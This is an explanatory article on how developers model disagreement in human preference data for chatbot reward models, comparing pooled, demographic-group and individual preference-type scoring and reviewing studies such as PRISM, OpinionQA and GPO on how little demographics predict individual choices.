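# Demographic Groups or Individual Preference Types: Two Ways to Model Disagreement over AI Responses

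## What does it mean to model disagreement over a chatbot's answers?

Companies train chatbots to give better responses partly by using many thousands of human choices. For each choice, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. People often choose differently. One prompt in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such comparisons, is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and covers style, personal taste and other factors. The other answers in 53 words that it depends on the individual's preference. Two people could disagree about these responses without either being mistaken. Ines might pick the long one because she wants help deciding, while Paul might pick the short one because he wants a quick answer.

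Developers who train a system on both choices must decide how to handle the disagreement. They can ignore who chose what and have the system learn one standard for everybody. They can use group conditioning, which gives the model each person's demographic attributes, such as age, gender or country, so that its scores or answers depend on them. Or they can use Ines's own choices to infer her preference type, which is a pattern of choices shared by people of any age or country, and treat her like others of that type.

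Disagreements like the one over the necklace are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted the pairs of responses on which annotators favoured different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. They found disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and other defects in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%.

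### From choices to a score

The record of one choice is a preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a note of which one the person chose. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt x and a response y and gives the response a score, r(x,y). No annotator supplies the score. The model has to work it out from the choices, through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

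P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response A to response B. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap between them, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

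Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss is close to zero if the model gave the actual choice a probability near 1, and large if it gave that choice a low probability. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

Once trained, the reward model stands in for human judges. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting behaviour. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the quantity to maximise as

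average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it usually assumes the same Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can also leave the chatbot unchanged, let it write several responses, and show the user the one with the highest score.

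### What a pooled score does with opposite choices

A pooled reward model gives a response the same score whoever the user is. Suppose it is trained on one choice from Ines, who picked the long response, and one from Paul, who picked the short one. If it scores the long response two points higher, it assigns a probability of 88% to Ines's choice and 12% to Paul's. The loss is 0.13 on her choice and 2.13 on his, an average of 1.13. With equal scores, each choice has a probability of 50% and the average loss falls to 0.69, the lowest that any scores can reach on an even split. The model therefore fits two people with opposite preferences best by scoring the responses equally, which is also what it would learn from people who had no preference and picked at random.

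Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in anonymous, forced choices fits three different populations equally well: one where everyone wavers, one with two firm camps of equal size, and one where everyone considers the responses tied and picks one only because the form requires it. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not distinguish them. Asking the same person twice reveals the firm camps, because people in them repeat their earlier answers even though two people picked at random disagree half the time. Letting people answer "no preference" reveals the ties. A developer who has only the anonymous choices cannot know whether to average over the disagreement, personalise responses, or ask users what they want.

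Under the training goal above, the odds of one response against another shift only if their scores differ. When the two choices cancel out and leave long and short answers with equal scores, a model that started out writing long answers nine times in ten will keep doing so rather than alternate between the two.

Besides making a divided public look indifferent, a pooled score can make it look unanimous, and real reward models often fail in this second way. They score each response from its text, so what they learn from one pair carries over to others. If longer responses win most comparisons elsewhere in the data, the long necklace answer may get a clear lead even though people split evenly over it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. The score gaps on disputed pairs were about as wide as those on pairs where annotators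 agreed. If narrow gaps were a sign of disagreement, disputed pairs would have narrower gaps than other pairs more often than the 50% expected by chance. On MultiPref they did so about 46% of the time when the model had learned from majority votes, and 44% when it had learned from every annotator's vote.

With three or more responses, pooling can also favour one that few people much want. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled score ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule based on how often, on average, people prefer a response to the alternatives. This rule takes only limited account of how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4,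 the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. On average, the long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 and the medium one 1. But the medium summary narrowly beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons, so the pooled score ranks it first.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that such training serves an "average user" who may not exist. That fairly describes the summary example, but pooling can still be useful. As Shirali and colleagues point out, a chatbot may have no way to identify a user's type, and on questions of truth or safety a common standard may matter more than individual taste.

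### Three kinds of score

The alternatives to a pooled score differ from it only in what else the model knows when it scores a response.

| Score | Extra information | People it can tell apart | What it needs from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, r(x,y) | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Group-conditioned, r(x,y,g) | Demographic attributes g | Members of different groups | The attributes |
| Individual, r(x,y,u) | A representation u of the person | People with different u | Usually some of the person's choices |

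A group-conditioned model is in effect a separate pooled model for each group. If Ines and Paul differ in gender and the model is given their gender, it can give them different scores. If it is told only that both are in their thirties and live in Portugal, it must give them the same scores for the necklace answers, so like a single pooled model, it can't account for their opposite choices.

An individual score avoids this but requires more data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe two simple versions. Developers can train a separate reward model on each person's choices, or train one shared model and put a user identifier before the prompt. Few users make enough choices to train their own model, so developers usually let u be a position among a few preference types. The model learns a few scoring patterns from everyone's choices, and then only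 has to estimate where a new person fits among them. Paul might be close to a type that likes short, direct answers, or somewhere between that type and another.

Both r(x,y,g) and r(x,y,u) describe what people prefer, but that doesn't determine which response is better. Another MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other offers some methods. Even if a model predicted perfectly which users want the methods, the developer would still have to decide whether the chatbot should supply them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) also note in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that predicting one user's preferences correctly does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a wider population.

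### How much a group label explains

Whether group conditioning helps depends on how much of the disagreement runs between groups and how much runs inside them. Variance gives a way to measure this. Write 1 for each person who prefers response A and 0 for each person who prefers B. The variance is the average squared distance of these numbers from their mean. It is 0 if everybody agrees and 0.25, its maximum, if people split evenly. For any division of people into groups, it separates exactly into two parts:

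total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

The between-group part measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average, and the within-group part measures how far members' judgments lie from their own group's average. The variance explained by a label is the between-group part divided by the total. This is the share by which the variance in people's judgments falls once their labels are known.

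Take two groups of 100 people. In the first, 60 prefer response A, and in the second, 40 do.

- Half of all 200 people prefer A, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so the between-group part is 0.1² = 0.01.
- Inside each group the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A gap of 20 percentage points therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variation. The other 96% is between members of the same group. The best guess based on the label is A for everyone in the first group and B for everyone in the second, which is right for 120 of the 200 people, or 60%, compared with 50% without the label. The difference between the groups is real, and a survey with samples of a few thousand people would easily detect it, but it is little help in predicting any one member's preference.

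For two equal groups spaced evenly around 50%, as here, the share of variation explained is the square of the gap between them. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other preferred A, the label would explain 36% of the variation and the best guess would be right 80% of the time. A label can also explain some of the variation without improving any guess. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other prefer A, the label explains about 5% of the variation, but A is the best guess for both groups.

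A low figure for variance explained can also make a useful effect look trivial, as the psychologist Robert Rosenthal argued for years about squared correlations. In the 60/40 example, the correlation between group and choice is 0.2, the same as the difference in rates, and squaring it gives the 4%. Rosenthal (1990) cited a trial of aspirin among physicians in which the squared correlation was 0.0011, and presented the result as a difference in outcome rates to show its practical importance. A developer who must choose one style of answer for each group, and knows nothing else about the users, would rather satisfy 60% of them than 50%. But the 4% matters when the developer claims to know what a particular user wants.

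Some real preferences are more lopsided than those in the example. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among responses that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the spread looked much the same across countries.

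Preference types can explain variation within a group only to the extent that each person's choices stay the same from one occasion to the next. Suppose that the 60 people in the first group who chose A would always choose A, and the other 40 would always choose B. Knowing the person would then explain all the variation that the group label doesn't. Now suppose instead that every member of the group picks A on 60% of occasions. The group's figures would be the same, but knowing the person would add nothing to knowing the label. Real people probably fall between these extremes. Dong and colleagues judge, by analogy with repeated survey questions, that people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Few datasets can be used to check this, because doing so requires repeated judgments by the same person. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that in PRISM, a dataset central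 to the research on demographic prediction, no two people even rate the same item.

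## How well do demographic attributes predict what an individual prefers?

People of different ages, genders, education levels and countries differ somewhat in what they want from a chatbot. These differences are small compared with the variation among people who share those attributes, so a demographic profile is little help in predicting one person's choice. Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset that links ratings of chatbot responses to detailed profiles of the people who gave them.

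For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked them to have six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something connected to their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country.

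In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt and saw up to four responses, each from a different model in a pool of 21. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its responses at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. The researchers instructed the models to stay within 50 words, so PRISM provides little evidence about length, a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref.

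### Topics and model rankings in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues first examined whether demographic attributes predicted what people chose to talk about. They used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, then estimated how much each attribute changed the probability that a person would raise each topic, holding the type of conversation constant. Of these estimates, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

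But people from different groups also asked many of the same things. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% had at least as wide a demographic mix as random sampling would give. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Participants who asked about the same thing still differed in which responses they liked.

The researchers then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, and repeated the ranking for separate groups. Among participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. A small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models became hard to determine, so a model could easily move several places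 by chance in a region with few participants. Performance also varied with the subject of the conversation, and one model did very well on controversial topics but poorly on open-ended ones.

People within a single country also disagreed widely. In the sample chosen to represent the US population, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown with three others picked at random.

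None of these results shows the share of variation in individual ratings that demographics explain. Kirk and colleagues report that a set of response features, including formatting and refusals, explained 6% of the variance in scores, but this doesn't measure differences between raters. Direct estimates for age, gender or country are hard to find. A later analysis of the PRISM survey gives enough detail for a rough calculation, but it covers what people say they want, not how they rate responses.

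### What people ask for in their own words

The survey asked participants to write instructions for an AI system in a few sentences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value in more than 23%. They then used regressions to estimate how the chance of making a request differed between demographic groups, with other attributes held constant. These are some of the larger differences:

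| Respondents | Request | Difference in percentage points | Share of everyone who made the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Helpfulness and friendliness | −12.5 | 23% |
| Men | Politeness | −5.6 | 22% |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | +11.9 | 18% |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −11.2 | 22% |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | −13.3 | 49% |
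| People from Germanic Europe | Prudence | +21.4 | 18% |
| People from the Nordic region | Customisation | +19.2 | 12% |

To find how much of the variation these gaps explain, the calculation has to allow for groups of unequal size. If a group makes up a share p of the sample and its rate differs from everyone else's by d, then

between-group variance = p × (1 − p) × d²

Gender explains at most about 2% of the variation in who asks for a friendly AI. The gap between men and other respondents on friendliness is 0.125. For a given gap, the between-group variance is largest when each group is half the sample, so here it is at most 0.25 × 0.125² = 0.0039. The total variance is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177.

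The gap for Germanic Europe is much wider, but it applies to fewer people. If people from Germanic Europe made up 5% of the sample, knowing whether someone came from there would explain about 1.5% of the variation in who asks for prudence. It would help predict the preferences of people from the region, but would be almost useless for the other 95%.

These figures are rough. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call their regressions exploratory, and they selected and tested the demographic variables on the same answers, which makes false positives more likely. But coding errors can hide real differences. Two people who coded the same sample of answers had an agreement score of only 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

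People also wrote down what first came to mind, which may not match what they choose. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for preferring a response.

One of the sharpest disagreements was over whether an AI should seem human. Of the 229 people who mentioned this, 131 wanted it and 76 did not. None of the demographic differences that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight is about this question.

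### Age in a larger study

HUMAINE, a larger study by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific, found that age mattered more than ethnicity or politics (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then chose an overall winner or declared a tie.

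The researchers analysed the choices with an extended Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Because it estimates all three adjustments together, it can separate, for instance, the effect of being older from the effect of political views that are more common among older people.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28. The figure was 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Older people declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group. The study did not cover gender or education.

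Ranks can make small differences in taste look large. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, and a slight change in people's choices is enough to swap two models that close. Suppose that 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer one model to another. The two models would rank in opposite order in the two age groups, yet if the groups were of equal size, age would explain only 0.16% of the variation in which model people chose.

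Differences in topic may also explain part of the age effect. Participants chose what to talk about, and PRISM shows that older and younger people tend to raise different subjects. For example, an older person may favour a model because it plans trips well, and a younger person who wanted to plan a trip might favour it too.

### Guessing a person's choice from a profile

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, used PRISM to test whether a profile can predict one person's choice, which comparisons between groups do not test. They gave a language model a participant's profile, a question and two responses, and asked which response that participant had preferred. The profiles could include details besides demographics, such as the participant's self-description.

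GPT-4, the best of the four models on this task, guessed correctly 72.8% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. GPT-3.5 was correct 65.6% of the time. The models then rated their certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for a confident answer. GPT-4 gave 120 confident answers, of which 108 (90%) were correct. In the remaining 871 cases, it was correct 70% of the time.

The profiles may not have given GPT-4 much information about people's tastes. Its overall accuracy was 72.7% with the full profile and the same when it saw only the least important feature of each profile. With that single feature, its confident answers were almost as accurate as with the full profile, with 81 of 92 correct.

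This is probably because many pairs contain one response that most people would prefer. GPT-4 could pick that response, and be confident when it was clearly better, while knowing almost nothing about the person. A fair test of a profile therefore compares accuracy with the profile to accuracy without it, rather than to 50%.

The profile did help in some tests. The accuracy of Command R+, a model from the company Cohere, fell from 72% to 67% when it was given only the least important feature. On questions from opinion surveys, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63% to 59%.

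These models are now old, but a better model could not recover information that a profile doesn't contain. Dong and colleagues also asked human judges to predict answers to 300 survey questions from profiles. The majority vote of three judges was right on 63% of them, and GPT-4 was right on 62%.

### Ratings of the same text by many people

Demographic effects are easier to look for in data on other judgments, such as how offensive a comment is, because several people rate each text, unlike in PRISM. These ratings show whether a model with many examples can learn to predict individuals' ratings from their demographics, although they are not choices between chatbot responses.

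Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five such datasets, with 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators:

| Judgment | Texts | Annotators | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 |
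| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |

They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave to a particular text. They built it in the same way as many reward models, with a final layer that turns the model's reading of a text into a rating. They compared four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
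- the text and an ID number for the annotator
- the text, the attributes and the ID

They also split the data in two ways. In the first split, the test set contained new texts rated by annotators whose other ratings the model had seen in training. In the second, the test set contained only annotators the model had never seen, although it might have seen the texts. The first split measures how well a model can learn the habits of known people. The second is closer to the situation of a developer who knows only a new user's demographic details.

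The researchers scored the predictions with a measure that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, so a model could not do well by always guessing the most common rating. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

| Input | New texts, familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text and attributes | Better than text alone | Almost no gain |
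| Text and ID | Much better than text alone | Almost no gain |
| Text, attributes and ID | About the same as text and ID | Almost no gain |

An ID number cannot help with a new annotator, because the model has no record of that person. Demographic attributes should help if they carry information that applies across people. If older people tended to find swearing more offensive, for example, a model could learn this from some older annotators and apply it to others. Attributes produced no real gain, which suggests that the model had learned very few patterns like this.

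### A rare profile works like an ID

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that attributes helped with familiar annotators because the model was using them to identify individuals. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less.

Suppose this man rates almost every tweet as "not intimate at all". The training data then pairs his combination of attributes with one low rating after another. Given a new tweet with the same combination, the model predicts another low rating and is usually right. But it has learned one man's habits, and we shouldn't expect the same ratings from other Pacific Islanders or other men in their forties. The model can't use the common profile in this way, because 16 women with different habits share it.

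The researchers tested this by scoring the two kinds of annotator separately. Attributes brought the largest improvements for people whose combination was unique in the test data, and no consistent or substantial improvement for people with the most common combinations. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible reason, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly, but a study of that idea would first have to rule out the ID effect.

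Testing a model on people who were in its training data can show a gain from demographic inputs even if the model has learned nothing that applies to the rest of their group. Adding more attributes makes this problem worse, because more people then have a unique combination of them.

These results are limited to annotators in the United States and to four attributes, which did not include politics or religion. The number of annotators was also modest. To make predictions for new annotators, the intimacy model had to learn from 182 people spread over many profiles, which may be too few to reveal a weak group pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic attributes did improve predictions and IDs did not.

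### How much of the variation attributes explain

A year earlier, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, had measured how much variation there was for such models to learn. For each of ten datasets of subjective ratings, they ran a regression with a separate average rating for each text, and estimated how much an annotator's characteristics raised or lowered their ratings. Most of the datasets included only demographic characteristics, but some also included attitudes or behaviour.

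The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The same method explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, although the characteristics there included political attitudes as well as demographics.

These percentages are shares of all the variation in a dataset, including the differences between texts. Almost everyone rates an insult as more offensive than a weather report, and that has nothing to do with who the annotators are. For disagreement between people, the more relevant figure is the share of the variation that remains once the differences between texts are removed. Hu and Collier's results contain enough detail to calculate it:

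| Judgment | Characteristics | Share of all variation | Share of variation between people rating the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Irony in social media posts | Demographics | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14.0% |
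| Social acceptability of behaviour | Demographics | 9.7% | 14.6% |

The last figure is the highest for any of the ten datasets, so in every dataset the annotators' recorded characteristics left at least 85% of the disagreement over the same text unexplained. Some of the unexplained disagreement may come from personality, moral beliefs or experience, and some from carelessness or changes of mind, but the regression does not show how much comes from each.

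Three of the five judgments that Orlikowski and colleagues studied also appear in the table: politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. The shares for these three are all close to the 4% in the 60/40 example, and on a five-point scale a difference of that size will seldom change the best guess for an individual.

Hu and Collier also gave the annotators' characteristics to six language models and asked them to predict individual ratings in four of the datasets. With this information, the predictions on average explained more of the variance in two datasets and less in the other two. The errors were smaller on average in the three datasets that used rating scales, so the information had some value.

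### Polarisation between groups

A more recent study, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Using two datasets of social media comments and two of chatbot conversations, it reports that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently contribute to polarisation in ratings of toxicity and hate speech.

Their measure of polarisation depends on the shape of the ratings for one text. It is 0 if the ratings form a single peak, as when most people choose 2 on a five-point scale and a few choose 1 or 3. It is 1 if they form two separate peaks of equal height. If a disagreement runs between men and women, the ratings of each gender taken alone should be less polarised than those of a random mixture. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore calculate, for each group,

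(polarisation within the group − polarisation within random groups) / (1 − polarisation within random groups)

and average over the polarised texts in a dataset. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the group is about as divided as a random set of annotators.

Most of the statistically significant values were small. In DICES-990, one of the two chatbot datasets, the value was 0.03 for men and −0.02 for women. For African American annotators, it was −0.04 in one chatbot dataset, 0.09 in the other and 0.21 in the larger set of social media comments. A few values were larger, such as −0.24 for women in the smaller set of comments and 0.53 for transgender annotators in the larger set, though the 0.53 is based on very few ratings.

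The changes in sign make it hard to describe a consistent effect of belonging to any group. The signs are also hard to interpret because the paper's explanation contradicts its formula. In the text, a positive value means that the group disagrees with others, but under the formula it means that the group is unusually divided within itself.

In the two datasets of social media comments, which mostly had five or six annotators per comment, the researchers checked every possible subgroup of three or more annotators for polarisation. Some comments were polarised in every subgroup, so no characteristic, recorded or unrecorded, could fully explain the disagreement among those annotators.

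These findings are compatible with the weak predictions elsewhere, partly because they answer a different question. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos excluded every text without polarisation and asked whether groups differ on the rest. Groups may differ on a few contested comments while their members give a similar range of ratings to everything else. A statistically significant effect can also be of little use for predicting one person's ratings.

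Group differences can also reverse from one text to another. Suppose women rate one comment 4 for toxicity and men rate it 2, while on another comment the ratings are reversed. Both genders give an average of 3. Hu and Collier's regression measures differences that stay the same across texts, so gender would appear to explain nothing, even though it accounts for all the disagreement on each comment. Their figures may therefore understate how much demographics matter on particular texts.

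Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model without this restriction. It took the text and the attributes together as input, so it could have learned that women and men tend to object to different kinds of comments. Even so, including the attributes barely improved its predictions of new annotators' judgments.

Both teams used DICES-350, a dataset in which more than 100 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos looked only at the ratings of unfair bias. They found significant values of −0.04 for African American annotators and 0.07 for Asian annotators, but no significant value for gender. Orlikowski and colleagues predicted judgments of safety and found that knowing a new annotator's race, age, gender and education made almost no difference to the predictions.

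## How are models steered towards a group's opinions, and how well does it work?

A demographic profile is little help in predicting one person's judgment, but some uses of a language model only require predictions about a group. For example, a polling company testing a draft questionnaire on a model may only need to know what share of Republicans would agree with a statement. Steering means shifting a model's answers towards those of a target group or person, through the prompt, examples or training. Researchers usually judge the result by distributional alignment, or how closely the spread of the model's answers matches the spread in the group.

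Naming the group in a prompt usually brings a model's answers somewhat closer to the group's opinions. Adding some of the group's real survey answers often helps more, though not for every model or country.

### From a survey to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark made of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 opinion polls by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Pew had recorded the respondents' demographics, so the researchers could calculate what share of each of 60 groups chose each answer.

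To get similar shares from a model, the researchers gave it a question with lettered options. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they read off the probabilities of the letters and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They left out refusals and compared those separately.

Suppose a question asks how much people worry about crime. These are a group's answers and those of two models:

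| Answer | Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Not much | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Not at all | 5% | 5% | 35% |

Both models put 30 percentage points in the wrong place, but Model A's error is milder, because "a fair amount" is close to "a great deal". OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes this into account. It is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Model A needs to move 0.3 by one step, so its distance is 0.3. Model B needs to move 0.3 by three steps, so its distance is 0.9. For a question with N options, the alignment score is

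alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

This gives 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9 for Model A and 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7 for Model B. A perfect match scores 1, and the benchmark averages the scores over all questions.

A simpler measure, total variation distance, adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result. It ignores the order of the options, so both models get 0.3. A lower score is better.

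A model can get a high alignment score without having learned anything about the group. In this example, a model that gave each option 25% would score 0.75, and so would one that always answered "a great deal". A score therefore means little unless we know how such simple guesses would score on the same questions.

To compare countries, researchers often use GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues built in 2023 from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Many of its questions have answers with no natural order, so the usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions of answers by how far each is from their average. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

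### Steering with a label

Santurkar and colleagues first tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without steering. Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored especially badly, from 0.66 for very conservative people to 0.72 for liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas real groups are divided. That answer was often the most common one among liberals and moderates, but the model didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

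The researchers then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They named the group in three ways:

- as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, such as one about where the respondent lives
- in a short self-description written in the first person
- in an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group

For each question, they kept whichever of the three prompts brought the model closest to the group's real answers. This makes steering look more effective than it would be in practice, because a developer without those answers could not know which prompt to pick.

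Even so, the improvements were modest. Most models moved closer to the target groups, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups better than others. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately. They also leave open whether its multiple-choice results apply to the open-ended text chatbots write.

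### Learning from a few of the group's answers

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, left out the label and used a small sample of the group's answers instead. Their method, GPO, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate, much smaller transformer, the type of neural network on which most language models are built. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads a survey question together with one of its possible answers. A program averages the model's internal representation of this text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. It repeats this for every answer to every question.
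2. The program pairs each embedding with the share of a group that chose that answer. A question with four options therefore gives four pairs.
3. It picks a training group at random and splits the questions into two sets. The small transformer receives the embeddings and the shares for the first set, but only the embeddings for the second.
4. The transformer predicts the missing shares, and the program adjusts it to make the real ones more probable. The program then repeats this many times with different groups and splits.
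5. For a new group, a developer supplies the real shares for a few questions. The transformer predicts the rest with no further training.

The transformer learns which answers tend to go together across groups. If groups that favour higher taxes on the rich also tend to favour more immigration, it can use a new group's answer on taxes to predict its answer on immigration. The order of the known answers doesn't affect its predictions, and no prediction depends on another.

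Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the 22 US groups and tested it on the rest, using embeddings from two small models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B. On average, its alignment scores were 7.1% higher than those of the best alternative, which trained the language model itself to use examples of a group's answers. For 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. The language models did worse with a group's answers in the prompt than with no steering, perhaps because the format was unlike anything in their training data.

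The researchers also tried giving GPO the group's label along with its survey answers. This lowered the alignment score from 0.946 to 0.926 with 80% of the groups in training, and also lowered it with the two smaller training sets. GPO's gains therefore come from the survey answers. It is not surprising that the label didn't help, because a small transformer trained on at most 18 groups has little chance to learn what an unfamiliar label such as "Hindu" implies.

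It is less clear how much GPO learned about what makes each group different. The test groups were new, but the transformer had trained on other groups' answers to the same questions, so it could do well by predicting roughly what Americans in general had said. Zhao and colleagues compared GPO with seven alternatives, but none of them simply used the training groups' average answer. That average would probably be hard to beat, because every group in OpinionQA was closer to the general public than any model was.

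GPO can also treat one person as a group. Zhao and colleagues selected 100 participants from each of the 15 polls, with 30 answers from each person, and used 12 of those answers to predict the other 18. Across the 15 topics, GPO was more accurate than the alternatives, including a prompt that listed the person's age, income, religion and other attributes.

### What real answers add to a label

Larger models can use a group's answers directly from the prompt. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared two kinds of prompt on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Persona steering only named the group, while few-shot steering also included five similar questions with the group's real distribution of answers. Since both prompts named the group, any difference in results came from the added data.

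The real answers led to a statistically significant improvement for every model except GPT-3.5. They also helped human participants guess the group's answers.

One of the three datasets was new and non-political. In it, 346 people rated how likely they were to read each of a selection of books. When Meister and colleagues steered the models towards Democrats by label alone, the models answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 33% and 12% for real Democrats. The models had overestimated how keen Democrats were to read, and adding examples of real answers greatly reduced this error.

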